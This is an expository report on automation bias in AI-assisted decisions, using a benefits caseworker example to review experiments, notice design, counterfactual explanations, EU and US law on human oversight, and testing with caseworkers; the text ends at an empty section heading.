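The caseworker and the aid disagree on 72 files, which include 21 of the aid's 30 errors. If an experienced colleague decided those 72 files correctly, only nine errors would remain. But if the caseworker always kept her own answer, there would be 60 errors, twice as many as if she had always followed the aid. Answering first therefore helps only if a disagreement leads someone to look again. The gain would be smaller in a real office, where a confusing file is likely to mislead both the aid and the caseworker.

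The user should be able to record "not sure" as her first answer. Otherwise the office forces someone who does not know the rules to guess, and she may then feel bound to defend that guess.

People who have answered first still defer to the aid. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports experiments in which laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

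The researchers then added steps only when trust was high or low. When a layperson's trust was above 8, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried counter-explanations, which give one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing them only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20% in cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. They helped less when people saw them every time. With an overconfident AI, trusting users who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading them closely.

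An office could not copy this method as it stands. Participants reported their trust after every decision, and the researchers could not infer it from behaviour accurately enough to replace asking. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, which caseworkers seldom do. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. An office might instead add a pause or a counter-argument only to certain files, such as refusals where a box is blank. This would keep the interruptions rare, but the experiments did not test choosing files this way.

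A warning takes less time than any of these steps. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, telling people that the system could make errors led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility did not. The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly. For the caseworker, a specific warning such as "This aid often counts wages from jobs that have ended" is likely to be more useful than a general statement that the aid can be wrong, because she then knows which document to open.

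### Where and when the output appears

An aid's answer may carry more weight if people see it before the evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with AI summaries of product reviews, like those on Amazon. The 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They read each product's description, then either an AI summary followed by customer reviews or the reverse. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale.

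When the summary came first, it moved people's attitudes toward its position by about 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The order hardly changed the influence of the reviews. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, so they may not have noticed how much the summary had influenced them.

Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when shown first. The paper's regression implies that a negative summary shown first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3. If people liked the product after reading the description, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise, which could explain some of this difference.

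The experiment measured opinions about products, which have no right or wrong answer, so it does not show that reading the evidence first improves decisions. But it suggests a simple change to the caseworker's screen. The employer's letter and the wage record could fill the page when she opens the file, with the verdict below them or on the next page. A large red "not eligible" at the top would put the aid's answer, a negative one, in the most influential position.

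### Evidence instead of a verdict

Some aids give no recommendation. A recommendation-driven aid proposes an answer, which the user accepts or rejects. With a hypothesis-driven aid, the user chooses a possible answer and the aid shows the evidence for and against it. The caseworker might first test "eligible" and see that the employer's letter supports it, then test "not eligible" and see that the wage record supports that. She would have to compare the dates to decide between them.

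Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two designs using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Let H be the share of true cases to which someone says yes, and F the share of false cases to which they say yes. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

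sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person tells the cases apart better, and a lower c means they say "yes" on less evidence. Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 eligible and 100 ineligible applicants and say "yes" when they judge someone ineligible.

| | Ineligible people refused | Eligible people refused | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
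| First caseworker | 69 | 31 | 138 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second caseworker | 84 | 50 | 134 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Their accuracy is almost the same, but the second caseworker wrongly refuses 19 more people. An office that measured only accuracy would hardly notice.

In the experiment, 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. One group had no AI, and another explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The other three groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. One received them alone, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. Everyone completed ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

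| Type of help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, even when they could explore alternatives. Those who saw only evidence needed about as much as people without AI. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but decisions took 48.5 seconds on average without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

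Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. People without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so lowering their standard balanced their errors more evenly. In a benefits office, the effect might also depend on the wording of the question. If people become readier to say yes, "Is this applicant ineligible?" would lead to more refusals and "Is this applicant eligible?" to fewer.

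The paper also concludes that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task shifted their standard just as much. But all the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about experienced caseworkers or doctors.

A hypothesis-driven aid may be too hard for a beginner, who has to know which answers are worth testing and what the evidence means. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills had 11 physicians and 10 medical students assess broken forearms in children. Each used one aid that recommended a diagnosis and treatment and another that gave feedback on the user's own ideas. When the aids were wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the feedback aid than with the other, and the physicians slightly better. With 21 people, the difference between the groups was far from significant, so this is only a hint.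 An office could give a new caseworker a list of the possible answers and the evidence for each, so that she doesn't have to come up with them herself.

### Second opinions

A second opinion shows the user that the first answer may be wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested always showing people a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation. Participants followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, whether the second opinion came from another person or another model. When participants could instead choose when to ask a peer, over-reliance fell in some cases without the same rise in under-reliance.

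The 200-file example shows how under-reliance can grow. Suppose the second opinion comes from a colleague who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are again unrelated to the aid's. The colleague and the aid disagree on 72 files, and the aid is right on 51 of them. A caseworker who drops the aid's verdict whenever the two disagree would avoid 21 errors and make 51 new ones. She should therefore check the documents or consult a reviewer when they disagree, and the screen could show which fact the colleague and the aid treated differently.

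A second opinion is also less useful when it shares a source of error with the first. Two models that use the same outdated wage record may both return "not eligible". A caseworker who took their agreement as confirmation would become more confident without being better informed.

### Explanations that persuade

In experiments, explanations often fail to help users catch an AI's mistakes, even though a flawed reason should reveal a flawed answer. Communications of the ACM describes a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found in a game and a simulated radiology task that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. However, the explanations also saved time and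 often improved accuracy.

The clearest recent test of written explanations is a field experiment at an innovation challenge, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 people screened 48 early-stage proposals. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes 72 of the screeners as experts and 156 as non-experts from the community. Some screened without AI, some saw an AI recommendation alone, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

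Over 3,002 decisions, people screening proposals with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. One group saw only the recommendations and another also saw rationales, and both made better decisions than the group without AI. Rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decisions further. Persuasive writing and consistency across the judging criteria drove the agreement, which suggests that people took a coherent story as a sign of a correct answer. There was also some evidence that rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

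*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the research, reports that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Eligibility for a benefit is less subjective than the promise of a new idea, and a caseworker can check a stated fact against a document. But if she does not, a fluent reason for refusing the mother could make a wrong refusal more likely to go uncorrected.

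### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than solving the task. They asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes erred, and varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation. Over-reliance depended on both kinds of difficulty and on how much money was at stake. They think many earlier studies found no benefit because the explanations did not save people enough effort in checking.

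This helps to reconcile the findings. Suppose the caseworker needs 20 minutes to assess the mother's file from the beginning. The aid could give either of two explanations:

- "The household's income is above the limit, so the application does not meet the requirements."
- "Monthly wages counted: $1,900, from a payslip dated 3 March. A letter dated 2 May mentions the same employer."

The first explanation may sound convincing, but she would still need most of the 20 minutes to check whether it is true. With the second, she can open the letter and see within a minute that the job has ended. Lane's screeners had no such document to check, and a written rationale cannot show whether an early idea will succeed.

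A useful explanation doesn't help people who avoid it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and use an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. In the registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), each participant decided whether to approve both of two loans or only one. Only some participants earned a bonus that depended on repayment.

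When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people more often overrode the recommendation that would have made the most profit. The explanation changed their decisions by giving them a fact they cared about. But people whose bonus depended on repayment tended to seek the prediction and avoid the explanation. They avoided it less when it was framed as purely financial or when demographic details were hidden, which suggests that they did not want to know about the unfairness.

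A second experiment found that participants also passed up explanations because they undervalued them, even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions. Chan attributes this to participants not thinking through how the explanation would help in each possible case. A benefits office that rewards caseworkers for closing files quickly should therefore put important facts, such as that the aid ignored a letter, on the main screen rather than behind a "show reasons" button.

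### The parole experiment

An explanation can also warn users about the aid itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American non-experts to grant or deny parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. Each person decided without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were right half the time and the charts were randomly generated, so neither contained useful information about a particular case.

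For each participant, the researchers calculated how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the chart, and they concluded that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column below shows the average gap that would arise by chance if every participant were 60% accurate for every group, which is close to the actual accuracy in all three conditions.

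| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by ethnicity, in points | Gap by sex, in points | Gap expected by chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation with chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Chance alone could produce the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the pattern in the table makes the fairness gain doubtful.

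The other results give little reason to adopt the chart. It did not significantly change overall accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI. With the chart, people's decisions to deny parole were more often correct, but their ratings of the system's usability fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Even after an introductory video, people correctly answered only about 60% to 65% of questions about the size and direction of the supposed bias. An office that knows its aid is unfair to a group would do better to fix the aid or refer those cases than to ask each caseworker to use a chart to correct for the unfairness.

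### The effort of disagreeing

A screen can make one answer much easier to give than the other. Suppose the caseworker can accept "not eligible" with one click, but has to write a reason and wait for a supervisor's approval to override it. If an override takes six minutes longer and ten of the day's 40 verdicts look doubtful, overriding all ten would take her an extra hour. She will probably override only the verdicts she is sure are wrong.

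The office may then misread its own records, because few overrides could mean either that the aid is accurate or that disagreeing takes too long. The detention tool that could no longer recommend release had a similar imbalance, since only release required a manual override.

It is reasonable to ask caseworkers to explain overrides in writing, because they can be wrong or prejudiced and their reasons may reveal faults in the aid. But caseworkers can also accept a verdict out of carelessness or prejudice, which will go undetected if the rule covers only overrides.

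The office could ask the caseworker to select the document that settles the case before she either accepts or rejects a verdict. This takes a few seconds if she has read the file but is hard if she has not. A text box would be easier to get past with stock phrases, although a hurried caseworker could still select any document. A supervisor could check a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

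Answering "Not sure" should take no more effort than the other answers. If a referral requires a two-page form while a refusal takes one click, the doubtful cases will again end as refusals. The office could also require extra work for decisions with serious consequences, rather than for disagreeing with the aid. Anyone who refuses an application would then have to give a reason, whether or not the aid recommended refusal.

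### Choosing a design

Adding all of these steps to every file would slow an office down and probably make caseworkers less attentive. The grant agency example shows how to decide where a step is worth the time. When its aid could only approve or refuse, it approved 500 applications, of which 25 were wrongful grants, and refused 500, of which 200 were wrongful refusals. Suppose an answer-first step takes four extra minutes per file and catches a quarter of the errors. On the refusals, it would take about 33 hours and catch 50 errors, or one for every 40 minutes of work. The same time spent on the approvals would catch about six.

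Under the agency's penalties, those 50 wrongful refusals total 50 points and the six wrongful grants about 25. The agency should therefore start with the refusals, even though it considers each wrongful grant four times as bad. An agency with different error rates might decide to start with the grants.

The choice also depends on the user's knowledge and the time available. No experiment has compared all these designs on the same task, so the following are starting points to test.

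| Situation | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Serious harm, enough time, experienced user | Show the documents, have the user answer first, then show the aid's answer. A colleague decides the disagreements. |
| Serious harm, enough time, new user | List the possible answers with the evidence for each, and make "not sure" an easy answer that leads to a referral. |
| Serious harm, almost no time | Show an action agreed in advance and review the decision afterwards. A forced pause could itself do harm. |
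| Many small decisions that are easy to reverse | Show the verdict with the fact it depends on, and add a pause or an answer-first step only on selected files. |
| Member of the public at home | Avoid forced steps. Show the facts the answer depends on and ask the user to correct them. |

A new caseworker can move from the second row to the first as she learns the rules. The office can judge when she is ready by checking how often the answers she records before seeing the aid's answer are right.

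The mother at home knows her own circumstances better than any caseworker, but she may know nothing about income limits, so she could not check "You don't qualify" without learning the rules. If the chatbot instead said, "I counted $1,900 a month from your job. Do you still work there?", she could correct a mistake before the chatbot gave her an answer.

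## Giving reasons that users can explain and people can contest

At home, the mother can correct the $1,900 because the chatbot shows her what it counted. At the benefits office, she needs the caseworker to tell her, and the caseworker has to get the figure from the aid. An office can test an aid by asking a new caseworker to explain to an applicant, in her own words, why the aid gave a particular result, how certain the result is, and what could change it. The caseworker can't explain any of this if her screen shows only "not eligible".

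To pass this test, an output needs six things. The amounts below are invented, and real benefit rules are more complicated.

| The output should show | In the mother's case |
|---|---|
| The facts used | Wages of $1,900 a month, from a payslip dated 3 March, and a household of three |
| The facts missing | Her rent, and a receipt for childcare |
| The rule or factors that decided | Income after rent and childcare must be no more than $1,400 a month |
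| The degree of doubt | The wages may be out of date, because a letter dated 2 May mentions the same employer |
| What would change the result | The end of the job, or at least $500 a month in rent and childcare |
| Who can review it | A named person, with a phone number and a deadline |

Consumer groups want much of this too. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, asks companies to disclose the system's purpose, the data it used about the person, and how that data led to the result. Its examples do not include missing facts or uncertainty, although these would show the mother that the office refused her because her file was incomplete.

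If the aid uses a statistical model, there may be no single rule to cite. In that case, the aid should show the factors that counted most for or against this applicant. A list of every factor the model uses would be the same for everyone, so it would not explain her case.

### Rewriting a refusal

Suppose the office's standard notice reads: "You are not eligible for food assistance. You may appeal within 90 days." The mother could appeal, but she wouldn't know what to dispute. A better notice would be:

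> We cannot decide your application yet. On the information we have, your income is $500 a month over the limit, but we think some of that information is missing or out of date. We counted wages of $1,900 a month, from your payslip of 3 March. We counted nothing for rent, because that box was blank, and nothing for childcare, because we have no receipt. For a household of three, the limit is $1,400 a month after rent and childcare. We also have a letter from your employer dated 2 May. Has your job ended? If it has, and you have no other income, you qualify. If you still work there, you qualify if your rent and childcare together cost at least $500 a month and you can show us proof. Please call Ana Ruiz on the number above by 5 June. She can change this result. If she can't reach you, we will decide by 19 June and write to you with our reasons, and you can appeal that decision even if you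 have no new documents.

The caseworker could explain this by saying, "We counted a job you may have lost, and we don't know your rent. Tell me about those and the answer will probably be yes." The notice gives no percentage because the doubt comes from two facts that the applicant could settle by phone.

The notice also contains a date for the decision, so her case can't stay open indefinitely.

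Clear refusals can be shorter. Someone whose payslip from last week shows $4,000 a month needs to know that this is $2,600 over the limit, what costs the office would deduct, and how to appeal. Expressing doubt about the decision would only encourage a pointless appeal.

### Counterfactual reasons

"With proof of address, the answer would be yes" is a counterfactual reason. It describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. To find one, a developer can treat the aid as a function f that turns the facts in a file, x, into an answer. The software then looks for a different set of facts, x′, that gives a yes and is as close as possible to the real ones:

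minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = yes

Here d measures how far apart the two sets of facts are. The method only requires running the aid repeatedly, so it works even if nobody can explain the model's internal calculations. It also gives the applicant something she can use.

One weakness of counterfactuals is that several can be true at once. The table shows what would happen if one fact in the mother's file were different.

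| Change | Income counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job has ended | $0 | $1,400 | Eligible |
| She proves $500 of rent | $1,400 | $1,400 | Eligible |
| She proves $300 of childcare | $1,600 | $1,400 | Not eligible |
| She earns $500 less | $1,400 | $1,400 | Eligible |
| A fourth person joins the household | $1,900 | $1,900 | Eligible |

The closest change depends on how the designer defines distance. If the software counts how many facts change, the four changes that lead to a yes are tied. If it measures distance in dollars, a $500 pay cut is as close as $500 of rent, and the job ending is further away than either, even though that is what happened. A notice that advised her to earn less would be accurate but harmful. The aid should therefore start with facts that are missing or in dispute, and only then suggest changes the person could reasonably make.

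Leaving out factors a person can't change can also hide grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose an aid for a housing grant gives applicants points and approves those with at least 80. One applicant has 74. Proof of address would add 8 points, and living in a different district would add 7. The notice lists only the proof of address, because he can't easily move. An otherwise identical applicant from the other district would have had 81 points and got the grant without the document. The notice is true, but it omits his district, which may be the factor he most wants to contest. It should list what he can do and, separately, which factors counted against him.

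A counterfactual also shows only that one change would have been enough to change the model's answer. It doesn't show how much weight the model gives each fact or whether that weight is justified. Changing one fact while holding the others fixed can be unrealistic too. If the applicant gets proof of address by moving into a new flat, his district and length of residence change as well, and the model may still reject his application.

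The reason a chatbot gives for its answer may have no connection to how it computed that answer. To find out whether a different fact would have changed the answer, a developer should change the fact and run the case again several times instead of asking the chatbot. The developer should report the counterfactual only if the answer reliably changes.

An applicant will read "with proof of address, the answer would be yes" as a promise. If the office retrains the model or changes the limit before he returns with the document, it may refuse him again. The office should either honour the statement for a fixed period or tell him when it might stop being true.

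### What a reviewer needs to change an outcome

A good notice achieves little if the person who answers the phone can't change the result. Reviewers need authority, time, and the original evidence, and they need to be able to disagree with the aid without being penalized.

Authority means Ana Ruiz can approve the application herself. If she can only recommend approval to a manager who usually follows the aid, the mother's call hasn't reached the person who decides. She must also be able to correct the record, or the aid will count the old wages again the next time the mother applies.

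If a file takes 20 minutes to assess from scratch, a reviewer can assess 22 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. If her office expects 60 a day, she has seven and a half minutes for each, so she will have to accept many of the aid's results without checking them.

She also needs the original evidence rather than the aid's summary of it. If her screen shows "wages: $1,900" but not the payslip and the employer's letter, she will repeat the aid's mistake no matter how carefully she works. It helps if she was not the caseworker who made the first decision, since people may be reluctant to admit their own errors.

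An office can penalize disagreement without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 appeals against refusals, reverses 30 and upholds 70, and gets a tenth of each wrong. She wrongly reverses three refusals and wrongly upholds seven. If the office audits only reversals, it finds three mistakes. She could reduce that number to zero by upholding every refusal, but her total mistakes would rise from 10 to 34. An office avoids this incentive by auditing a random sample of both kinds of decision.

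The office should also learn from reversals. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the model or its rules. If Ana Ruiz reverses ten refusals in a month because the aid counted wages from jobs that had ended, the office should fix the aid rather than wait for more people to call about the same error.

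### Data protection law and two credit rulings

Under European Union law, a merely formal review is already suspect. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows decisions based solely on automated processing only where they are necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises them with safeguards, or where the person has consented. The word "solely" seems to let offices avoid these limits by having a caseworker click "confirm", since the decision is then at least partly human.

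The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Court asked whether the loan decision was decisively based on the score, even if someone at the lender could decide otherwise. By the same reasoning, an office whose caseworkers confirm almost every "not eligible" result may be making automated decisions under Article 22.

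The paper notes that the law does not make clear how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly prove whether a human really made a decision. The office's records might help. If a caseworker confirmed 196 of 200 verdicts and typically took 20 seconds over each, it would be hard to argue that she had assessed every file.

The Court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a woman who wanted a phone contract. As BEUC recounts, an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain why, partly to protect its trade secrets. The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of such decisions, and that the company had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles behind her actual result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result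 might be. Such an explanation would be counterfactual, so the weaknesses of counterfactual explanations also matter legally.

BEUC concludes that an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to use their other rights. Someone with a right to correct errors must be able to see them, and someone protected against discrimination must know which factors affected the decision. This is also a good standard for notices outside Europe. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, so an office that relies on it should check the current wording.

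### Refusals of credit in the United States

The GDPR does not protect the mother because she applied to an American office. Federal rules for food assistance require that she receive a written notice explaining any denial and her right to a hearing.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Telling someone that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute errors.

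Regulation B's official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system used, and that the lender can't leave out a principal one. Under these rules, a lender in the housing grant example would have to disclose the applicant's district if it was a principal reason. But the commentary also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the person. A lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without telling the applicant whether one more year would have been enough. Such a notice could comply with the law and still fail the caseworker's test, because nobody could use it to tell the applicant what would change the result.

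### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to make effective human oversight possible. According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 14*, people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override an output, among other abilities listed by DLA Piper.

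Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matches part of what Ana Ruiz needs. "Support" could include time and access to the file, but the wording quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* does not mention these or any protection for people who disagree.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation for affected people themselves. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, apart from systems in the annex's second category, critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.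 The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It may therefore be most useful when a caseworker used the aid's output but really did weigh the evidence, because the decision was then not automated under the GDPR.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but not Article 86. The postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them, and Article 86 is outside those sections.

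| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as benefits or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for products under Annex I such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanations for affected persons | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but possibly of no use before 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

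The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is uncertain. Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) guidance, written before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps that as the general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start in December 2027. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not. Because the text does not settle the question, a cautious office would answer requests for explanations now.

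Under the European Union regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that never significantly changes its system might never have to. This exception limits the whole Act, so it may limit Article 86 too.

An applicant also has to know that an AI system was involved before she can ask about it. The duty to tell people this is in Article 26, so it does not begin until December 2027 for uses such as benefits. BEUC recommends that companies explain decisions without waiting for a request and, if they think they owe no explanation, promptly say why. Current law requires neither. Article 85 of the Act gives people the right to complain to the authority that supervises the AI market, and BEUC argues that an explanation should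 contain enough for them to recognise a breach and use that right.

Some aids fall outside the Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* considers SCHUFA's scoring system unlikely to count as AI under the Act's definition, and a simple rule-based form may not count either. The paper also criticises an exemption for systems whose provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because a human properly reviews their output. Automation bias may make that review ineffective. This is less of a concern for eligibility aids, because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, but it remains a concern for other aids that are only supposed to support a decision.

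### Can the law reduce a bias by requiring awareness of it?

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, questions whether that is enough. A provider could try to comply by adding "Users may over-rely on this system" to the manual. The new caseworker could read and agree with this warning but still have only seven minutes to review a file that takes 20.

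The duty also falls on the wrong party for many of the causes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the office controls workload, training and how it judges its staff. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to raise awareness too, for the causes they control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus has meanwhile softened a related duty, so that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

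Enforcement would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely shows that someone was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the aid. An authority would need to examine many decisions and know the right answers. In an example the paper takes from other researchers, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80%. The person overseeing the system may still consider the selection fair, and without an agreed right answer nobody can show that she deferred too much to the system. Bias would be easier to prove in benefit decisions, where the rules usually determine the right answer once the facts are complete.

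Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk in naming only this bias. A provider that wants to show compliance might design its aid to encourage people to reject outputs, including correct ones. If the caseworker overrides a correct "eligible", the mother loses her benefits, just as she would if the aid had wrongly judged her ineligible. Lawmakers may deliberately accept some of these errors so that people keep making the decisions.

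Article 14 also requires oversight to be "effective", and the case for the provision rests on this requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning that changes nothing can't meet it, so providers must take steps that actually make over-reliance less likely. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, so that the required measures can change with the evidence. Until the standards do so, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions staff received and how long staff spent on each decision.

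The experiments described earlier partly support both sides. A warning made participants in a hiring task check more, but a major review concluded that instructions cannot prevent the bias. Awareness may therefore help a caseworker who has the time, documents and authority to act on it. A regulator would learn more by asking an office about these working conditions and for its reversal records than by asking for proof that staff had read a warning.

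## Testing the system with the people who will use it

An office has no reversal records until it has refused people's applications. But before using the aid on real applications, it can have caseworkers decide practice files with the aid to see whether they catch its mistakes. Testing the aid alone can't show this, because a caseworker may accept its wrong verdicts or reject its right ones.

### Running the test

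The office needs files whose right answers it knows. It can take closed cases, remove the names, and have two experienced colleagues decide each one separately without seeing the aid's verdict. Some of the files should be as incomplete and disorganised as those that arrive in the post. The test then has six steps:

1. Recruit people who will use the aid, including new staff, and assign them at random to work with it or without it.
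2. Have everyone decide each file and record a first answer, which can be "unsure".
3. Show the aid's verdict to those working with it, including some verdicts that the office knows are wrong. Have the others look at the file again without a verdict.
4. Ask everyone for a second answer, which can again be "unsure".
5. Pass the unsure cases to whoever would decide them in practice.
6. Compare the final decision on each file with the right answer.

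The wrong verdicts should be mistakes the aid has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. The group without the aid shows how much people improve just by looking a second time. If that group's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 65%, the office should not credit the aid with a similar gain in the other group. Letting people answer "unsure" shows whether advice replaces doubt with wrong answers, as it did in the film experiments.

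Asking people to answer before they see the verdict can make them more careful. If the real screen will show the verdict immediately, the office should also test a group that sees it immediately. The office could also leave time between the two answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) left two weeks between pathologists' unaided and AI-assisted assessments in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

### A test with 125 caseworkers

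Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) ran much of this test with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. Two experts in auditing benefit decisions had confirmed the correct answers. Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 had no help and 94 saw prewritten chatbot suggestions. The share of correct suggestions varied from 53% to 100%.

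| Share of chatbot suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76.3%, only three points more than those with the middle group of chatbots. They would have scored at least 96% by following every suggestion. An office whose aid is already right 90% of the time may therefore gain more by helping staff recognise its correct answers than by making it more accurate.

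Wrong chatbot suggestions made caseworkers considerably less accurate. On 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this figure to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easiest questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two thirds.

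The caseworkers could not judge how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimate of that accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

Gosciak and colleagues did not record caseworkers' answers before showing them each suggestion, so they could compare groups but not count how many right answers each caseworker gave up. They kept the 37% of participants who failed an attention check, reasoning that caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work. An office that excludes distracted people from its test may overestimate how well its staff will perform with the system.

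### An example with 400 cases

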